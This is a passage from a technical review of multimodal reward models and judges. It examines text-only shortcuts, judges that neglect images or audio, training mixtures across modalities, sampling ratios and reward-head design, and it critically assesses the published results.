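But a wrong label can also contradict both the wording and the image. Both losses are then high, and the pair gets a weight of about 0.5. If the full model starts to memorise the label and its loss falls to 0.5 while the twin's stays at 2.0, the weight rises to 0.8. The weight rises in the same way whether the full model has understood the pair or memorised it. Li and colleagues used a single pass over the data, which keeps the risk of memorisation small, but the risk would grow with more passes. They didn't test the method on deliberately mislabelled data.

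### How much reweighting helps

Reweighting raised mean out-of-distribution accuracy from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered in-distribution accuracy from 91.4% to 90.2%. Shortcut-Failure Degradation fell in all six tests. Out-of-distribution accuracy rose less in smaller versions of InternVL2, by 6.4 points with 2 billion parameters and 6.8 points with 4 billion, compared with 10.4 points with 8 billion.

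Li and colleagues then used the reward models to choose among 64 answers from InternVL2-8B on three benchmarks. MM-Vet tests a range of visual skills, LLaVA-Bench tests helpfulness and reasoning, and MMHal-V tests whether answers are faithful to the image.

| Reward model | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (no selection) | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, ordinary | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
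| VLFeedback, reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, ordinary | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, ordinary | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

The reweighted model did better in all nine comparisons. In three cases, selection with an ordinary reward model gave worse results than no selection, while selection with the reweighted model gave better results than no selection. However, GPT-4o graded the answers on all three benchmarks, and it also tends to neglect images when judging.

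The experiments cover three datasets and one family of models, and they test only answers about images. All the reward models kept their vision encoders frozen, and the experiments compare the method with ordinary training but not with other ways of reducing shortcuts. The method also needs pairs that the text-only twin gets wrong, and in a dataset like POVID, where the twin reaches 99.5% accuracy, very few such pairs are soon left to emphasise.

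### Newer judges without the image

Later studies have mostly tested generative judges, which don't train on one preference dataset and so have less opportunity to learn its quirks, but can still neglect the image. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) compared the accuracy of six judges with and without images. Images raised accuracy by 1.9 to 4.0 points on VL-RewardBench. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, their effect ranged from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 2.9, and GPT-4o scored 66.5% with images and 65.5% without them. Even with images, the judges were wrong about a third of the time or more, so their accuracy had plenty of room to improve.

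Zou and colleagues attribute the neglect of the image to a preference for informative answers, meaning those with more explanation, facts or detail. In one example, the question is what a park is called. The better answer is that the photo doesn't show the name, and the worse one is a name supposedly carved on a bench. The judge correctly answered the question itself, saying that the name wasn't visible, but chose the invented name when comparing the two answers.

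To measure this preference, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. When people preferred the more informative answer, GPT-4o as a judge agreed with them 85.3% of the time. When they preferred the less informative one, it agreed only 26.3% of the time. This 59-point gap could be exaggerated because GPT-4o also marked which answers were more informative, but Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 53 and 41 points. People preferred the more informative answer in 68% of the pairs, so a judge could do fairly well by favouring detail. With equal numbers of the two kinds of pair, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%. Equalising the length of the answers reduced GPT-4o's gap only to 44.6 points, much as balancing lengths had done little to stop the text-only reward models.

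Judges make these errors only partly because they fail to recognise what is in the image. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave judges pairs of answers, one correct and one with a false visual claim, and separately asked them about the visual fact. Qwen2.5-VL-7B misjudged 30.5% of the pairs. In 14.0% of all pairs it also got the visual fact wrong, but in 16.4% it got the fact right and still failed to prefer the correct answer. Judges did much better when the false answer also contained bad reasoning, which they could detect from the text.

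### Showing the judge the wrong image

A judge that uses the image should give a good answer a much lower score if an unrelated picture replaces the right one. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested 26 models this way, with scores from 1 to 10. They measure the fall as a share of the largest fall possible from the original score, and count a rise as zero. A drop from 9 to 5, for example, counts as 4/8, or 0.5.

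| Judge | Fall with a black image | Fall with an unrelated image |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.751 | 0.904 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.680 | 0.959 |
| o3 | 0.276 | 0.337 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.147 | 0.250 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.082 | 0.208 |
| Average of all judges | 0.287 | 0.516 |

Judges differ greatly, and general ability doesn't explain the differences. GPT-5.1 is a strong model, but it usually took off few points when the picture was black or unrelated to the answer. LLaVA-Critic, a model trained specifically to judge, did no better. When Lee and colleagues replaced the question instead of the image, the average fall was 0.976, so the judges reliably detected a mismatch between two pieces of text.

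A judge shown a black image may have no correct score to give, so Lee and colleagues let three judges decline to answer. The judges declined in 7% to 26% of cases. When they did score an answer with a missing input, the score fell by even less than it had when they couldn't decline.

These scores are for single answers, so they give limited evidence about preferences. A judge could take five points off every answer that comes with a black image without changing how it ranks two answers. Gemini 3 Pro's results show that it detects a missing or mismatched image, but they don't show that it checks each claim in two competing answers.

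A blank image is also a poor test of whether a judge uses what the image shows, because the judge may react more to the absence of an image than to its content. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, found that four proprietary judges changed their verdicts in 77% of cases when the image was blank and in 57% when it was an unrelated picture. Four open-weight judges changed theirs in 24% of cases with a blank image and 41% with an unrelated picture.

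Editing one detail of the image is a more precise test. Khanbayov and Kurban took an explanation with one false visual claim, such as the wrong height for a bar in a chart, and edited the image to make the claim true. They measured how often this changed the judge's verdict, then subtracted how often harmlessly re-encoding the image file changed it. A judge that ignores images scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1.

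But a judge may get a low score either because it ignored the image or because it failed to detect the edit. To distinguish these cases, Khanbayov and Kurban also checked whether the judge scored a correct explanation above the false one on the original image. A judge that ignored the image would do this at most half the time if the wording of the explanations didn't hint at which was correct. On 22 science questions, Llama 3.2 Vision detected the false claim every time on the original images but never changed its verdict after the edits. The editing test alone would have wrongly suggested that it ignored the images.

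The earlier test of adding a dog to the photo needs the same precaution, because a reward model whose preference doesn't change may have failed to detect the dog. On the two larger datasets, the typical judge responded to only about 54% of edits to details that it could read in the original image. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest judge tested, did best overall, averaging 0.70 on the editing test and 0.87 on the detection test.

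### Making the judge check the image first

Several remedies for generative judges add a step that makes the judge compare each claim with the image. In BIRCH, which Zou and colleagues propose, the judge uses the image to correct both answers, merges the corrections into one reference answer, and compares the original answers with it. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge from 66.5% to 75.8%, and roughly doubled the time per pair for the one model they timed. An ordinary image caption didn't help GPT-4o, probably because a caption written without the answers often omits the details in dispute. Even with BIRCH, GPT-4o was right on only 45.3% of the pairs in which people preferred the less informative answer.

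A simpler approach is to change the instructions. When Lee and colleagues told judges to inspect the question, image and answer separately before scoring, average reliability across all their tests rose from 0.660 to 0.726 for a Qwen3-VL model and from 0.612 to 0.645 for GPT-5 mini.

Park and colleagues instead train the judge. They take a correct answer, change a visual detail such as a colour, number or position, and then make a third version that also has faulty reasoning. Reinforcement learning rewards the judge for ranking the three in that order. Accuracy on pairs that differ only in a visual claim rose from 76.6% to 85.7%. The method resembles POVID's, so the altered answers could contain similar clues. Training a text-only model on the same data would show how well the answers can be told apart by wording alone.

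### Reward models for generated images

When two images are generated from the same prompt, a judge can't tell from the text which is better. *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) tested a Qwen3-VL judge on image editing and visual reasoning, two tasks from Multimodal RewardBench 2. The judge's accuracy fell close to chance when the images were blank or shuffled. The small effect of images in the tests by Zou and colleagues therefore depends on how much the text reveals about the right answer, and is not a fixed property of multimodal judges.

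However, preference training can weaken a reward model's ability to check an image against its prompt. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) measured this with SmolVLM2, a small vision-language model. Training on preference pairs alone lowered its score on tests of visual understanding from 76.1% to 69.4%. The largest loss, 16.6 points, was on WhatsUp, a test of where objects are in relation to each other. Adding a second kind of training data, CrossPairs, raised the overall score to 73.6% without reducing accuracy on preferences. People's choices between generated images may depend largely on appearance, in which case preference pairs would do little to train a model to track where objects are.

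### Can audio judges do without the audio?

A model can answer many questions about recordings from the text alone. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a multiple-choice question about what makes a "moo" sound in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*. They tested eight audio-language models on three benchmarks, and without any audio the models kept 60% to 72% of their accuracy on average.

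That range makes the problem look worse than it is, because guessing alone gives about 25% accuracy. On MMAU, mean accuracy was 68.6% with the audio and 44.6% without it, so the models kept 65% of their accuracy but only 45% of their advantage over guessing. On the other two benchmarks, MMAR and MMAU-Pro, they kept 29% and 42% of that advantage. *MedMosaic* (2026), a benchmark of medical audio, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 60.5% to 38.1% without the recordings, and presents this as evidence that the audio matters. Yet the model kept 63% of its accuracy, about the same share as in the results that Foo and colleagues consider worrying.

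Foo and colleagues also split the recordings into fragments. Of the questions that a model answered correctly only with audio, 3.0% to 4.2% needed more than one fragment. The true share is probably higher, since a lucky guess on any one fragment counts as success.

These models were answering questions, but Chan and colleagues' benchmark gave similar results for models that judge answers. The recording added only about 3 points to Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy. *Hearing Between the Lines* (Chandra, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on pairs of spoken replies from voice assistants. On SpeakBench, it matched people's choices 51.4% of the time when it processed the audio and 59.8% of the time when it had only transcripts. On S2S-Arena, the figures were 78.6% and 78.8%.

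The labels were partly responsible, because people who gave only an overall preference seem to have paid most attention to what the replies said. Chandra and colleagues therefore had raters judge content, voice quality and expression separately. On expression, which covers qualities such as tone and emotion, the judge with audio scored 21.4% on SpeakBench, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four possible verdicts. A text-only judge given a transcript and measurements of pitch, energy and emotion scored 39.6%, so the recording contained useful information that the audio judge didn't use.

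Audio judges may also rely on the order of the clips. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models trained on single recordings tend to choose a clip by its position when a tester joins two clips. A tester could detect this by swapping the clips, but not by removing the audio.

The most direct test for speech keeps the words the same and changes only how they are spoken. In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) recorded each request in two tones of voice and paired each recording with a suitable reply. A judge that relied on the transcript would choose the same reply for both recordings and be right half the time. In a harder version, the user becomes frustrated at different points in a conversation, and the best reply depends on what caused the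 frustration.

The Gemini, GPT and open models tested often matched two recordings to two replies correctly but did worse when given one recording and asked to choose a reply, which is a judge's usual task. Some failures resembled those that Park and colleagues found with images. The judge could identify the emotion, and could choose the right reply when told the emotion in words, but still chose wrongly from the recording. The short requests were hard for people too, with a median accuracy of 63%, so errors on them are weak evidence of a flaw in the judges. The judges had particular difficulty with the longer conversations, where people chose the right reply about 90% of the time.

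## Which mixture of modalities should a reward model be trained on?

Training on several modalities usually gives a better all-round reward model than training on one. Four groups have tested this by training the same base model on different parts of their data. The model trained on the mixture rarely did much worse than a specialist at the specialist's own task, and sometimes did much better. But a mixture usually contains more training pairs than any of its parts, so some of the advantage may come from the amount of data rather than its variety.

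### Written answers and generated outputs

Jin and colleagues trained MiniCPM-o 2.6, an omni-modal model, on three parts of their dataset separately and then on all of it. The table gives accuracy on pairs without ties.

| Training data | Pairs | Text answer | Answer about an image | Answer about a sound | Generated image | Generated video | Generated sound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
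| None (base model) | 0 | 74.0% | 66.1% | 69.8% | 58.5% | 61.2% | 54.8% |
| Text answers | 74,277 | 85.3% | 67.2% | 74.6% | 51.5% | 49.8% | 58.1% |
| Answers about images | 161,302 | 85.8% | 73.7% | 74.3% | 47.6% | 54.9% | 63.6% |
| Generated images and video | 81,803 | 59.8% | 55.4% | 63.5% | 67.8% | 73.6% | 58.8% |
| All of the above | 317,382 | 85.8% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 67.1% | 72.8% | 66.4% |

The sharpest division is between judging written answers and judging generated images or video. Training the model on only one of these made it worse at the other, which researchers call negative transfer. Training only on generated images and video made it 14 points worse at judging text answers, and also worse at judging answers about images and sounds.

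The full mixture avoided both losses. On each of the benchmark's nine tasks, it beat the best of the three specialists or came within a point of it. Its largest lead was 2.8 points, on generated sound, which could easily be chance with 396 test pairs. Mixing therefore helped mainly by letting one model do both jobs about as well as the specialists.

The results differ when the test includes ties. Training on generated images and video then lowers text accuracy from 61.4% to 52.3%, a smaller drop than without ties. Text-only training appears to improve accuracy on generated video, from 39.7% to 43.9%, but it lowers that accuracy by 11 points when ties are excluded. The full mixture raises accuracy on generated sound from 21.9% to 64.0%, even though it contains no audio preference pairs.

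Most of that 42-point rise comes from how the test handles ties. Only 15 of the 411 pairs are ties, so a scalar model that scored the clips at random and never declared a tie would get about 48%. The base model scored 26 points lower, with only about 90 pairs right, so it evidently answered "tie" far too often. The trained model avoided this mistake because it outputs scores, with a tie threshold that Jin and colleagues tuned on the test itself.

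With ties excluded, accuracy on generated sound rises from 54.8% to 66.4%. The gain is too large to be chance, though part of it could come from switching from written verdicts to scores. Training on answers about images alone produced most of the gain. It helped more than training on generated images and video, which seems closer to judging generated sound, but it also used twice as many pairs.

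The kind of pair can matter as much as its modality. Jin and colleagues also trained a model without the 69,000 instruction-tuning pairs, which state a criterion for the judgment. It scored 62.3% on text answers, well below the base model's 74.0%, even though it was trained on 50,000 text pairs. Every pair in their benchmark comes with a written criterion, so a model that has learned only general preferences will often choose an answer that is better overall but fails the criterion. Much of what carried over from answers about images to plain text was probably the skill of applying a criterion. Removing the instruction-tuning pairs made almost no difference to accuracy on generated sound.

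The format of the training examples also matters. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) compares two ways of using 50,000 preference pairs for generated images to train a judge of answers to multimodal prompts. The judge reached 53.0% accuracy across three benchmarks with Omni-Reward's approach, which is little better than guessing, and 63.1% with a reformulated version of the pairs. Some of the negative transfer from generation to understanding may therefore come from the format, which developers can change without collecting more data.

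### Do images and video help with audio?

Kong and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Omni-RRM on different combinations of image, video and audio pairs. Every pair consists of two written answers, so the division between understanding and generation doesn't apply.

| Training data | Pairs | Image test | Video test | Audio test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (base model) | 0 | 53.7% | 58.1% | 58.7% |
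| Audio | 11,800 | 52.4% | 65.8% | 63.8% |
| Video and audio | 24,000 | 53.0% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| Images and audio | 28,800 | 55.7% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Images, video and audio | 41,000 | 58.5% | 67.4% | 65.1% |

Removing either images or video from the training mixture lowers accuracy on all three tests, and training on the full mixture scores 1.3 points higher on audio than training on audio alone. Kong and colleagues take this as clear evidence that the modalities help one another. The results do suggest this, but most of the differences are very small.

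If two judges made independent errors, a 1.3-point difference between them would need about 11,000 test pairs to stand out clearly from chance. Judges tested on the same pairs share many errors, so perhaps half as many pairs would be enough. The image test is smaller than that, because Kong and colleagues use only the reasoning score from VL-RewardBench, which has 1,250 pairs in total. By the same standard, a difference on all 1,250 pairs would have to be about 4 points. Only the 5.5-point loss on images from removing the image pairs is larger than this, and it is the least surprising result in the table.

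The scores are averages of three runs, but the paper doesn't report how much the runs varied. It mentions the three runs when describing testing, where the judge's verdicts are somewhat random, so all three may use the same trained model. If so, differences between training runs would add further uncertainty. Adding images to audio lowered audio accuracy by 0.3 points, adding video raised it by 0.2, and adding both raised it by 1.3. Images and video may only help in combination, but random variation would produce the same kind of pattern.

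The total amount of data also varied. The full mixture has three and a half times as many pairs as the audio set, so its small advantage on audio could come from training on more comparisons. A model trained on 41,000 audio pairs would be a fairer comparison, but Kong and colleagues have only 11,800.

Practice at comparing answers seems to account for much of the improvement. Training on audio alone raised accuracy on video by 7.7 points. The full mixture raised it by 9.3 points, and the mixture without video pairs raised it by 8.9. The trained model's accuracy also rose by 5.1 points, from 63.5% to 68.6%, on the written version of HH-RLHF, the chatbot dataset behind the audio test, and by 6.4 points on the spoken version. If the two tests use similar pairs, most of the audio gain came from better judgment of text, and a smaller part came from better use of the speech.

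Another result in the same paper casts more doubt on how much the other modalities help with images. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 67.1% on the image test after training on all three modalities, while the same base model scored 68.0% in a different experiment after training on image pairs alone. The image-only experiment removed test questions that resembled the training data, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but they provide no evidence that video and audio pairs helped the larger model judge images.

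### More variety or more training?

The strongest evidence for mixing comes from UnifiedReward. Wang and colleagues trained LLaVA-OneVision, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, to judge answers about images, answers about video, generated images and generated video. They trained a separate model for each task, then added one related task at a time, and finally trained on all four.

| Training data | Answers about images | Answers about video | Generated images | Generated video |
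|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (base model) | 29.6% | 48.2% | 53.2% | 50.2% |
| The tested task only | 47.4% | 74.2% | 64.0% | 62.4% |
| The tested task only, with as many training steps as the full mixture | 49.0% | 75.5% | 65.0% | 63.1% |
| Understanding and generation in one modality | 50.4% | 78.6% | 65.9% | 64.9% |
| Images and video, for one kind of task | 52.7% | 76.6% | 67.6% | 70.7% |
| All four tasks | 66.1% | 84.0% | 70.9% | 79.3% |

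The full mixture beat the specialists by 7 to 19 points. Training each specialist for longer by repeating its own examples raised its score by only 0.7 to 1.6 points. Longer training therefore does not explain the mixture's advantage, but its larger collection of examples might, because new examples are more useful than repeated ones.

Another of their experiments goes further towards ruling that out. A model trained on 10,000 samples from each task, 40,000 in all, scored 58.1% on answers about images, while a specialist trained on 50,000 samples from that task alone scored 47.4%. On generated video, the small mixture scored 71.5%. The paper labels its video benchmarks inconsistently, so this score could be from either of two, but it is higher than the video specialist's score on both. On the other two tasks, the mixture was only 1 to 2 points behind specialists with more than 50,000 samples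 each. Training on a variety of tasks clearly helped here, particularly for answers about images.

Wang and colleagues also tested each specialist on the other three tasks, and every one improved on the base model. For example, training on generated images raised accuracy on answers about images from 29.6% to 41.0%. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, however, training on generated images and video lowered accuracy on answers about images by 11 points.

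The difference probably comes from the starting points. LLaVA-OneVision's 29.6% is far below chance, so it must have either failed to give usable verdicts or strongly favored the wrong kind of answer. Almost any training in comparing outputs could correct that. MiniCPM-o was already a fair judge of written answers, so it had more accuracy to lose. Even the image-answer specialist scored slightly below chance. The full mixture's largest gain over it was on hallucinations, from 38.3% to 78.4%, compared with 54.5% to 60.5% on reasoning. The large gains from mixing may therefore be partly specific to weak judges.

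### Why text pairs can improve judgments about images

In *BaseReward*, Zhang and colleagues trained the same vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, separately on each of 11 preference datasets. Some of the reward models trained only on text did as well on image benchmarks as those trained on images. On Multimodal RewardBench, four text datasets gave overall scores of 68.4% to 71.4%, and the three best multimodal datasets gave 65.3% to 69.8%. (For one of these, R1-Reward, the paper reports both 61.7% and 67.9%, and this range uses the higher figure.)

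The next table compares several of the datasets. The mathematics and safety scores come from Multimodal RewardBench and the hallucination score from VL-RewardBench. The last column is the average score on two text-only benchmarks.

| Training data | Pairs | Mathematics | Safety | Hallucination | Text-only benchmarks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (prompted to choose) | 0 | 65.9% | 77.6% | 58.3% | – |
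| R1-Reward (multimodal) | 200,000 | 79.0% | 38.2% | 78.4% | 71.2% |
| MMPR (multimodal) | 2 million | 75.1% | 97.7% | 95.5% | 64.7% |
| Tulu-3 (text) | 65,000 | 72.8% | 94.7% | 60.4% | 71.2% |
| Olmo-2 (text) | 378,000 | 73.9% | 85.4% | 57.6% | 75.2% |
| Ultra-Hard (text) | 63,000 | 76.7% | 60.2% | 62.6% | 76.9% |
| Other text sources | 63,000 | 73.2% | 82.5% | 61.6% | 65.1% |
| Seven datasets together | 2.8 million | 82.7% | 81.5% | 92.2% | 74.8% |

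Zhang and colleagues attribute the success of text pairs to the large amount of safety and mathematics data in them, and the results mostly support this. Compared with the untrained model, all four text datasets improved mathematics by 7 to 11 points, and three improved safety. But text has no general advantage over multimodal data on these subjects. Among the single datasets in the table, the best mathematics score came from R1-Reward and the best safety score from MMPR, both of which are multimodal.

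On hallucinations, the four models trained on text pairs scored 57.6% to 62.6%, about the same as the untrained model, while training on the multimodal datasets raised accuracy to between 78% and 96%. This helps explain how text can be useful here even though Li and colleagues found that text-only shortcuts do so much harm.

The words in a text pair contain everything needed to choose the better answer. For example, two solutions to an algebra problem might differ in one step, with the label favouring the correct one. A reward model that learns to find such errors can use the same skill on a question about a chart, once it has read the numbers from the image. When the model trains on pairs that should require the image, it can instead learn a shortcut from the words, such as rejecting long captions, even though the words don't determine which answer is better.

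Text pairs can contain misleading patterns of their own, such as a preference for detail, and a reward model could carry these over to images. Zhang and colleagues didn't test their models without images, so we can't tell whether text training made the models rely less on the image. The high hallucination scores need the same check, because the judges that Zou and colleagues tested did almost as well on VL-RewardBench without the images.

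When Zhang and colleagues added the three multimodal datasets to the four text ones, accuracy on text-only benchmarks didn't improve. Training on the combined 2.8 million pairs gave 74.8%, less than the 76.9% from Ultra-Hard's 63,000 pairs alone. Ordinary language models of similar size, trained on the same text pairs, did better still. A developer who needs the most accurate reward model for text therefore has some reason to keep a separate text-only model.

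The combined set gave the best mathematics score and the best overall scores on both image benchmarks. However, Zhang and colleagues don't report results for a model trained on the three multimodal datasets without the text, so it isn't clear how much the text contributed to these scores.

Developers can also train on the modalities in sequence. *MSRL*, by Wang and colleagues, first trained a generative reward model on about 400,000 text pairs, then on multimodal pairs with each image or video replaced by a caption, and finally on the images and videos themselves. The caption stage also included text pairs so that the model wouldn't forget what it had learned. Accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose from 66.6% to 75.9% without any additional multimodal preference labels. The method also trains the model to reproduce its caption-based reasoning when given the image, so text pairs alone may not account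 for the whole gain.

### Sampling ratios

None of the four groups describes giving any modality extra weight. They appear to have pooled their data and used every example equally often, so the sizes of the datasets determined the mixture. In Jin and colleagues' training data, 51% of the pairs are answers about images and only 4% are generated videos. MMPR alone makes up about 70% of the pairs used by Zhang and colleagues, and text about 20%. The other two mixtures are more even. Omni-RRM's training pairs are 41% images, 30% video and 29% audio, and each of UnifiedReward's four tasks has between 21% and 29% of the samples.

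In the most direct test of the ratio, Wang and colleagues varied the number of training samples for each of UnifiedReward's tasks.

| Samples of generated video | Samples of each other task | Generated video | Answers about video | Generated images | Answers about images |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 71.5% | 73.0% | 62.1% | 58.1% |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 71.0% | 74.3% | 64.9% | 60.2% |
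| 10,000 | 30,000 | 69.8% | 75.9% | 66.0% | 61.5% |
| 20,000 | 30,000 | 72.0% | 76.2% | 66.4% | 61.1% |
| 30,000 | 30,000 | 72.9% | 77.1% | 66.9% | 61.8% |

When the data for the other three tasks tripled, generated video's share of the samples fell from 25% to 10%, and accuracy on it fell by 1.7 points. The number of generated videos had not changed, so the extra data for the other tasks caused the drop. Adding more generated video reversed the drop. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should balance their samples. But the drop was small, and the other three tasks gained 3 to 4 points each from the extra data, so discarding that data to equalise the shares would have lost more accuracy than it gained.

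The alternative is to repeat examples from the smaller modality. If Jin and colleagues had given their four types of data equal shares while keeping the number of examples per pass the same, each generated-video pair would have appeared almost seven times, and only about half of the pairs about images would have appeared. Repetition gives the smaller modality more influence, but also gives the model more chances to memorise individual pairs. The UnifiedReward specialists improved a little with repetition, which suggests that moderate amounts are safe.

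Developers also have to decide which quantity to balance, and two projects that train other kinds of multimodal model chose differently. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) describes an encoder trained on image, video, audio and audio-visual examples in a ratio of 64:16:64:16. Because the video and audio-visual examples contain many more tokens, this ratio gives the four types nearly equal shares of the tokens. *Boosting Omni-Modal Language Models* (2026) instead balances output tokens, using a billion each from audio, image, video and plain-text tasks.

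Neither rule carries over directly to a scalar reward model. The Bradley-Terry loss has one term per pair, whether the pair compares ten-word captions or three-minute songs, so balancing tokens would leave long recordings with fewer comparisons. Balancing pairs is also imperfect, because a modality with many easy pairs influences the model's weights less than its share of the pairs suggests.

The quality of the added data can matter more than the ratio of modalities. In *DT2IT-MRM*, doubling a set of 470,000 pairs by adding uncurated data lowered overall accuracy from 79.4% to 75.5%, while adding a similar amount of curated data raised it to 80.5%. Kong and colleagues found a similar effect within a single modality. When they replaced half of their image pairs with an equal number from LLaVA-Critic, a public dataset, accuracy fell from 68.0% to 62.0%.

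Audio remains the least tested part of the mixture. Kong and colleagues didn't train a model on images and video without audio, so we can't tell from their results what audio pairs contribute to the other modalities, or whether a judge of spoken prompts needs them. None of the four groups tested the effect of including pairs that require judging sound and picture together. *VA-Judger* notes the same gap in two earlier vision reward models. A more informative experiment would keep the total number of pairs fixed, vary the share of audio from none to all, and test each model on real recordings with and without the sound.

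## Should each modality have its own reward head?

Each modality probably shouldn't have its own reward head as a general rule. A head trained on one modality learns nothing directly from preference pairs in the others, and its scores aren't comparable with those of other heads. The case for a separate reward model for plain text is stronger. The evidence is indirect, because none of the developers discussed here compared a shared head with a head for each modality on the same data.

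### One head for everything

The simplest design uses a single head for all modalities. Jin and colleagues built their scalar reward model this way, so the same weights score a written answer, a generated image or a sound clip. Developers put the judging criterion in the system message, a block of instructions before the prompt, so they can use the same head to score a caption for accuracy or for vividness without retraining it.

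A shared head can also score a modality for which it has no training pairs. Jin and colleagues' shared head did this for generated sound, where a separate audio head would have had no pairs to train on.

However, a shared head may be too simple if it is a single linear layer, which gives each feature of the network's internal state one fixed weight. If a feature measured how detailed a response is, the head would reward detail equally in a photo caption and in a safety warning. Adding a second layer, with a nonlinear activation function between the two, lets the head weigh detail differently depending on the other features. If some of those features indicate the modality, a two-layer head could partly replace separate heads.

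Zhang and colleagues trained the same vision-language model with seven different heads. Tanh and SiLU are activation functions.

| Layers | Activation | VL-RewardBench, overall | VL-RewardBench, hallucination | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | None | 71.2% | 67.4% | 87.1% |
| 2 | None | 71.7% | 68.8% | 90.0% |
| 2 | Tanh | 74.8% | 76.7% | 90.1% |
| 2 | SiLU | 76.5% | 79.7% | 92.9% |
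| 3 | SiLU | 71.4% | 67.2% | 90.6% |
| 4 | SiLU | 69.1% | 63.4% | 88.2% |
| 5 | SiLU | 73.5% | 73.2% | 88.8% |

A two-layer head with SiLU did best on both benchmarks, beating a single linear layer by 5.3 points on VL-RewardBench. Most of the variation came from the hallucination questions. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues report one score per head and chose the winner on the test itself. Two other results suggest that chance plays a part. On VL-RewardBench, five layers did better than three or four. Two layers without an activation function can't compute anything that one layer can't, but their scores differ by 2.9 points on MM-RLHF-RewardBench. The experiment is still a good reason to try a slightly larger shared head before building several. It didn't include audio, and Zhang and colleagues didn't check whether the better head processed images and video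 differently.

### Heads for qualities, annotators and actions

Some reward models produce several scores or use several heads, but these don't correspond to modalities. The music reward model by Ma and colleagues gives each clip one score for musicality and another for how well it follows the prompt. Frozen encoders process the description, the lyrics and any reference recording, and zeros replace any missing input. A small network combines these inputs with the generated clip and produces both scores. Training minimises the average of the two losses. This design suits pairs in which one clip sounds better and the other follows the prompt more closely, since a single score would have to combine the two judgments.

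*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses several heads to handle disagreement between annotators. Its reward model scores the movements of simulated robots, which one person might judge by speed and another by smoothness. The model has four heads, called experts, and a small network, called a router, that takes a whole movement as input and gives each expert a weight. The final score is the weighted average of the experts' scores. Policies trained with this reward model had the highest average results in each of three groups of tasks, although no method did best on every task.

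The most detailed evidence on where to specialise also comes from robotics. *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that estimates how much of a task, such as folding a pair of shorts, a robot still has to do. One network classifies the robot's current action as one of 21 types, such as pulling or pressing, or as none of them. The type determines which of eight routers the model uses, and that router selects two of ten experts to make the estimate. The experts receive one representation that combines three camera views, the name of the task and the robot's physical state.

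The experts alone helped very little, and telling the model what the robot was doing helped more. On held-out demonstrations, a similar model without experts or action types had a mean squared error of 0.036. Adding experts with one router lowered it to 0.034, adding the action types lowered it to 0.026, and giving each group of actions its own router lowered it to 0.020.

Chen and colleagues then moved the experts from the head into the backbone, the main network that combines the inputs, and the error rose from 0.020 to 0.033. They also had both versions classify 36 attempts at each of two tasks as successes, partial successes or failures. The version with experts in the head classified 33 attempts at folding shorts and 30 at cleaning a whiteboard correctly, compared with 22 and 23 for the version with experts in the backbone. Both versions spread the work across their experts about as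 evenly, so underused experts don't explain the difference.

They argue that the backbone should build one shared representation of the scene, which different experts in the head can then interpret. Experts in the backbone process each camera view or piece of text separately, and later attention layers have to combine the results. This part of the argument doesn't fit the experiment as they describe it, because they put the experts in the backbone's last block, which has no attention layers after it.

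Chen and colleagues also argue that a router inside the backbone may take "modality-identity shortcuts". Whether a vector came from a camera or from text may be its most obvious property, so the router may sort vectors by source instead of by content. This is plausible and would be a danger in a multimodal reward model, but they don't report how often it happened. Their results support sharing the backbone and putting any specialisation in the head, but not dividing the head by modality, since every estimate in their system uses all the modalities together.

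### Separate reward models

Training separate reward models separates the modalities most. The *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Xiaomi, describes two reward models used to train a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. The text-only one started from the language model MiMo-7B, and the multimodal one started from MiMo-VL-7B. Both were trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs ranked by another vision-language model. During reinforcement learning, a program chose the reward for each prompt by task type. For some tasks, such as mathematics and counting, the reward came from fixed rules instead of a reward model.

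The report gives no results for a single combined reward model, so it doesn't show whether separation helped. Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence. They found that language models judged text better than multimodal models did in their tests, so they recommend the same arrangement as Xiaomi's, with a text-only reward model for text prompts and a multimodal one for the rest.

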